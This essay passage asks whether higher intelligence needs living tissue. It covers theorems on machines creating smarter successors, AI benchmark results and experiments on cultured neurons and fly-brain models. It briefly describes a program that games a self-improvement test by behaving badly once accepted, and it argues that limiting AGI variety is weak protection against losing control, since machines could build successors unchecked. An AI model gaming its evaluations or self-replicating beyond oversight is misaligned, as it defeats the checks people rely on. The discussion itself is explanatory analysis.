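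That defence is reasonable, but the aspect is narrow. A child could beat its parent at engineering, medicine and long-range planning, and so score higher on Legg and Hutter's measure, while knowing fewer ordinals. A system can also have a high ordinal score and be useless in practice. A short program that derives every consequence of the standard axioms of set theory would score extremely well, provided those axioms are true, because the measure has no time limit. But the program might take billions of years to reach a proof of one particular theorem.

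### Trust without proof

The theorem requires a creator to score higher than the machine it creates, but a machine can copy itself, and the copy has the same score. Alexander answers that the theorem doesn't apply to copying, because the machine can't know that its copy is truthful. This follows from William Reinhardt's 1985 result that a truthful machine of this idealised kind can't know both its own code and its own truthfulness. *A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2013) constructs a machine that knows its code but not its truthfulness. Timothy Carlson had shown that a machine can instead know that it is truthful and that it has some code, without knowing which.

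Researchers studying how an agent could trust its successors have met the same difficulty. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which calls it the Löbian obstacle, says that agents are inconsistent if they trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that an agent that delegates decisions must approve in advance every judgement its delegate might make, but can't even affirm that its own reasoning is sound.

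Alexander's reply rescues the theorem but shows how much it demands of a creator. An idealised machine can't vouch even for a perfect copy of itself, yet it could go on making copies forever without any loss. It could also make something smarter:

1. X copies itself and gives the copy, Y, two extra pieces of information: X's code and the statement that X is truthful.
2. X really is truthful, so the added statement is true and Y is truthful as well.
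3. Y now knows X's code and truthfulness. The proof never used the fact that X had created Y, so it works equally well with the two machines swapped, and Y outranks X.

Y can then do the same, and so can each of its descendants. This resembles the sequences that Turing studied, in which each system adds the assumption that the previous one is consistent. X creates a smarter machine alone, but without knowing that Y is truthful. The theorem therefore limits only lone creators that must know their creations are truthful. Creating machines without this knowledge is risky because if X had one false belief, all its descendants would trust it.

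Engineers routinely train neural networks without knowing that everything the networks state is true, even though they can read every weight. They usually know of false statements the networks make, and they judge the networks by tests. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, describes coding agents that edit their own code in a search that favours versions with better benchmark scores. It also reports that an agent's benchmark score doesn't always reflect its potential for further self-improvement.

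Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic test that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject everything else, if programs may run for any length of time and take the test's verdict into account. Someone could write a program that runs the test on itself, then behaves badly if the test accepts it and well if the test rejects it. A test that requires a proof of improvement never accepts a bad update, but it misses infinitely many good ones.

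Tests with a time limit avoid that problem but can mislead in another way. Suppose a program can solve ten tasks, but all too slowly for the test, so it scores zero. Each update lets the program solve one task quickly enough to pass but destroys its ability to solve another. After five updates it scores five, but the number of tasks it can solve has fallen from ten to five. Moser and colleagues say their theorems don't rule out self-improvement. They also note that the theorems don't cover tests that consult a human, who can bring in information from outside the system.

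### Learning from the world

The creator, X, knows the code of its creation, Y, at the start, but Y may later learn things that X never knew. For instance, a mathematician might tell Y that a certain program is a notation. Alexander replies that Y will have made only finitely many observations at any given moment, and that someone could tell X exactly what they were. X could then allow for them and would outrank Y again.

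This shows that a fully informed X would stay ahead, provided it still knew that Y was truthful. But it doesn't show that Y ranks lower than X did when it created Y. An endless line of machines could keep improving if each generation learned something new, without anyone having to keep all the ancestors running and up to date. The reply also depends on giving X outside information, which a lone creator was supposed to do without.

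Observation can therefore take the place of a second parent. Even for creators that insist on proof, the theorem requires only that what goes into their descendants comes from more than one source, not that biology or sex be involved. The second source could be another machine, a library or a telescope.

Alexander suggests that people worried about losing control of AGI could limit its variety, and that a world with only one AGI would restrict its ability to reproduce. This would be weak protection, because the machine could learn from its surroundings and could create successors without first proving them truthful.

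## What existing machines and cultured neurons show

Researchers can use existing machines to test whether intelligence requires biology or merely appeared first in living things. If higher intelligence needs living tissue, machines should fall short in reasoning, planning or learning, and better engineering shouldn't close the gap.

### Research mathematics

Epoch AI, a research organisation, commissioned a set of unpublished mathematics problems called FrontierMath. The hardest, Tier 4, are research-level problems that might take a specialist weeks to solve. A program checks the final answers.

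In late 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems in one run, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38 per cent in 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September and claims in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98 per cent. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, gives the score as 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems and reports that Epoch AI has declared the tier saturated.

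The corrections were necessary because two of the original problems had faults that affected earlier scores, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The test also leaves out much of a mathematician's work, since someone else chose each problem knowing that it had a definite answer, and a model can find that answer without writing a complete proof. Even so, few people could solve any of these problems, and solving them takes abstract reasoning in any ordinary sense of the term.

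### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can cope with a situation that nobody has explained to it. The player gets a series of small turn-based games without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all the games. When the organisation ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored about half a per cent.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two very different scores for Astra. They come from two harnesses, which are the software that connects a model to the games:

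- **The Standard harness** treats every company's model alike. As a game goes on, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write down. Astra scored 62.7 per cent.
- **The Provider Adapter harness** uses memory features that the model's developer designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. Astra scored 99.9 per cent.

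The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to pass the test with it. The other harness seems fairer for comparing models with people, because people don't lose their train of thought between moves.

ARC Prize also counted actions to measure how much experience a player needs. About 500 members of the public had tried the games, and the baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing many more actions than people. Astra also invented a compact notation for the objects, rules and plans in each game.

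Roli and colleagues argued that an algorithm can't recognise progress when a task takes several steps and nobody has told it what matters. Astra repeatedly recognised such progress in the games. Roli and colleagues can reply that the games are a small world in Jaeger's sense, since each has fixed rules and a fixed goal. ARC Prize makes a similar point when it explains why it doesn't call Astra a general intelligence.

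### Long tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Human experts attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
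4. The 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is one half.

The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the machine works on it. METR (2026) estimated it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, though a later correction changed some of its estimates.

The figures for the strongest models are much less certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The tests contain few long enough tasks, and METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more. It estimated the rest, and calls any horizon above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks.

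The early growth may also look more impressive than it was. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI systems as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which added longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

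Marcus more or less argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that most employees would be dismissed if they succeeded only half the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates how long the tasks that AI companies' own staff give to their models can be if the models are to succeed 80 per cent of the time. After some adjustments of his own, he gets about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's tests are 33 to 41 times longer. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas an employee's request may be vague or depend on months of shared background. Models can therefore be good at long, well-specified tasks and still fail at short, messy ones.

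### Where machines still depend on people

The remaining weaknesses are mostly in choosing what to do and judging whether it was worth doing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tests. In one, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

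In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. METR also asked six models to shorten the training time of a small language model that volunteers had already improved about 78 times. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the two best models sped up training by about 1 and 1.5 per cent. The project's maintainer thought most of the ideas were usable but many weren't very original.

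OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the share of its own staff's two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed alone rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October 2026. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for running finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that people must correct.

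People still supply most of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that the researchers who ran Astra's initial training credited every central idea to a person. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers described developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea worked well only after the agent suggested a change.

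Pezzulo and Levin distinguish between solving a given problem flexibly and finding new kinds of problem to solve, and they count both as intelligence. Current machines seem much better at solving problems than at finding them. This gap is serious, since higher intelligence includes long-range planning and open-ended learning. But the critics' arguments from biology don't predict this particular gap. It has also been shrinking, although OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may reflect which tasks researchers choose to delegate.

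### How much text a machine needs

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or word fragments. That is roughly 12 trillion words. A child hears perhaps 100 million by the age of 12, so the ratio is

$$\frac{1.2\times10^{13}}{10^{8}} = 120{,}000$$

A child also learns by seeing and touching, and the eyes send the brain far more data than the ears do. But children born blind learn to talk and reason too, so vision can't explain most of the difference. Evolution may explain more of it, by giving every child a brain with a good initial layout and good rules for learning.

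If so, brains have a better way to learn, and the question is whether only living cells can use it. One reason to doubt this is that programmers have already reduced the amount of text that some abilities require. In 2023 the BabyLM Challenge invited researchers to train language models on at most 100 million words. The best entries did better on tests of grammar and comprehension than some models trained on trillions of words. None of them could do research mathematics, so the experiment narrows the gap only for language.

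A model needs huge amounts of data mainly for its initial training. Astra learned new games from fewer actions than people needed. But a model's weights usually stay the same after training, so unlike a person, it has to rely on notes and other stored text to keep what it learns from a game. Those are a poor substitute for learning over a lifetime.

### Whether the intelligence is borrowed

People who think intelligence needs life can reply that these machines borrowed theirs from the people who wrote their training data. This could mean that the models have seen the answers. There is some reason to suspect this, since OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the original 48 in Tier 4, while Epoch AI kept the other 20 private. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI had and 55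 per cent of those it didn't. The difference is not statistically significant, but if the model had relied on leaked answers, it should have done better on the problems OpenAI had.

Models are strongest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. Developers train them in these fields with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries its own solutions and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Some of the skill therefore comes from the model's own trials. This is evidence against a better version of the reply, which is that models can only rearrange what people have already worked out. If that were true, we would expect models to do best where there is plenty of human writing to draw on and worst where they have to discover something. But they are weak at assessing philosophical arguments, although people have written a great deal about how to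 do it.

The reply could also be that the machines' abilities came from humans. Today's language models would not exist without human writing, and nobody has built a machine with broad abilities that learned without it. In 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone, by playing against itself. It beat the best existing programs but could do nothing else. A machine that reached the human level in many fields by the same method would refute the claim that machines must get their abilities from humans.

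Until then the claim may be true, but it concerns what intelligence needs in order to arise. Human mathematicians also depend on other people's writing, and we still call them intelligent because they can apply what they learned to new problems.

### Imitation, and whose intelligence it is

If machines merely imitate intelligent behaviour, they should fail when there is nothing to imitate. ARC-AGI-3 was meant to test this, so Astra's success counts against this reply. The evidence is weaker because we don't know what Astra was trained on. ARC Prize has published some of its games, and a developer can train a model on many similar ones without seeing the private set. The reply would gain support if models scored much lower on a new kind of game that people still found easy, or if they failed whenever a familiar problem was slightly reworded.

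Marcus suspects that recent gains come in large part from added tools, such as programs that run and check code, rather than from the language models themselves. He may be right. Astra built maze solvers and planners for individual games when ARC Prize let it write and run programs, and ARC Prize attributes the results to the model and its tools together. The tools also run on silicon, so the disagreement is about which part of the machine produced the gains.

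Someone may instead use "imitation" to mean that a machine performs without understanding, however good or novel its performance is. No test score could refute this claim, just as none could refute Searle's argument, and the claim gives us no reason to expect a machine to fail at any task.

The reply that a machine's intelligence isn't its own can be tested if it means that people must keep directing the machine. OpenAI's reports about who supplied the ideas currently support it. It would be false of a machine that chose a fruitful line of research, pursued it for years and recognised by itself which results mattered. Bruiger could still credit the machine's makers, but he could do so whatever the machine did, so his version of the reply can't be a prediction about what machines can do.

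### Neurons that play Pong

Experiments on living neurons approach the question from the other side, by putting biological material in place of a computer program. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at the company Cortical Labs and several universities described DishBrain, a layer of about 800,000 human or mouse neurons growing on a chip covered with electrodes. They connected it to a simplified version of Pong, in which a player moves a paddle up and down to hit a ball:

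1. Eight electrodes stimulated part of the culture. The choice of electrode indicated the ball's height, and the rate of the pulses indicated its distance.
2. A computer compared the activity in other regions of the culture and moved the paddle up or down accordingly.
3. When the paddle hit the ball, the culture received a brief, regular burst of stimulation. When it missed, the culture received four seconds of irregular stimulation.

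Because the neurons had no incentive to win, Kagan and colleagues relied on a theory by Karl Friston, one of the team, that neurons tend to change their activity in ways that make their input more predictable. Rallies became longer within about five minutes. Neither control set-ups without living neurons nor cultures that received no feedback showed this improvement.

The improvement was modest, and the cultures appeared to start afresh in each session. Kagan and colleagues called their neurons sentient, meaning that they responded adaptively to sensory input. In 2023 Fuat Balcı and many other scientists objected that the experiment didn't justify words like "sentience" and "intelligence".

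A simple process might also explain the result. If irregular stimulation disrupts the pattern of activity that led to a miss, and regular stimulation leaves a successful pattern alone, the culture will tend to settle into patterns that hit the ball. W. Ross Ashby's homeostat, an electrical device he built in 1948, worked this way. It changed its own connections haphazardly whenever one of its needles moved too far, and stopped changing them when all the needles were steady. Neurons may do something more sophisticated, but the Pong results can be explained without it.

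In 2024 Vincent Strong, William Holderbaum and Yoshikatsu Hayashi showed that a block of salty, water-filled polymer gel can improve at Pong. They used electrodes to signal the ball's position to the gel and moved the paddle according to currents in it. Over 20 minutes, its accuracy rose by up to 10 per cent as charged particles moved and left a trace of earlier positions. The gel received no feedback about hits and misses, so it had a kind of memory but wasn't learning to win. Still, its improvement suggests that getting better at the game isn't by itself a sign of anything that only living tissue can do.

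### Whether living neurons learn faster

In a 2024 preprint, Moein Khajehnejad, Kagan and colleagues compared the cultures with three standard reinforcement-learning programs. Each program played about 70 rounds, roughly as many as a culture plays in 20 minutes. The cultures improved more, even when the programs received only the positions of the ball and paddle, so having to interpret a picture doesn't fully explain why the programs learned more slowly.

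It is a fair comparison of how much each learned from 70 rounds, and the neurons' speed is impressive. But the programs start with random weights, and their designers intended them for problems where they can play millions of rounds. Given enough rounds, such programs play Pong far better than any culture has. Other programs learn much faster than these three. EfficientZero, which Weirui Ye and colleagues described in 2021, plans ahead with a model of the game that it learns as it plays. After two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it scored above the human level on the median game. The comparison therefore shows that the neurons beat three particular algorithms, which isn't enough to show that they beat silicon in general.

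Later experiments used organoids, small balls of brain tissue grown from stem cells. In 2023 Hongwei Cai, Feng Guo and colleagues converted recordings of eight people pronouncing Japanese vowels into electrical pulses and delivered them to an organoid. An ordinary program learned to identify the speaker from the organoid's response. The program's accuracy rose from about 51 to 78 per cent over two days, and a drug that stops neurons from changing their connections prevented the gain. The tissue was evidently learning something, but conventional software does much better on the same recordings.

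Ash Robbins and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz, connected organoids of mouse tissue to a simulated pole that falls over unless its base keeps moving. Most organoids performed better when a reinforcement-learning program chose the training signals than when the signals were random. Because a digital program chose the training, it is hard to say how much of the success was due to the neurons.

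None of these cultures can plan or reason, even those made of human neurons, so living neurons are not enough for higher intelligence without the right organisation. Researchers would have to copy a culture's connections, and the rules by which they change, into a computer and see whether the copy learned less well to find out whether living material adds something that no other material could. Nobody has done this, because nobody can yet record all those details from a living culture.

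### A fly's wiring without the fly

Simulations of the fruit-fly brain reproduce its organisation without its tissue. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of every neuron in an adult female's brain, nearly 140,000 in all, and some 50 million connections between them. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned most of the map into a computer model. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The model includes which neurons connect, how strongly, and whether each one excites or inhibits the next, but it leaves out nearly all the other chemistry that Cao describes.

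When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. The model also predicted which other neurons take part. The researchers checked such predictions in real flies, for instance by switching neurons on with light, and about nine in ten were correct. The same year, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a model of the fly's motion-vision circuits from a wiring diagram. They didn't know the properties of the individual neurons, so they used gradient descent to find values that let the network detect movement. The simulated neurons responded much as real ones had in 26 earlier studies.

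These results support the view that organisation explains much of how animals behave, at least in simple reactions, but they support no stronger claim. A hungry fly responds to sugar more readily than a full one, partly because chemical signals alter how its neurons respond, but Shiu's model has no hungry or full state. Its neurons don't fire until someone activates them, and its connections never change, so it can't learn.

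A wiring diagram also isn't enough to reproduce an animal's whole behaviour. In 1986, biologists published one for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, but no simulation yet does everything the worm does. Missing measurements could explain this, since the diagram doesn't give the strength of each connection or the effects of the worm's many signalling chemicals. If a model that included all of these still couldn't learn a smell that real worms can learn, critics could point to a specific ability that seemed to require living tissue.
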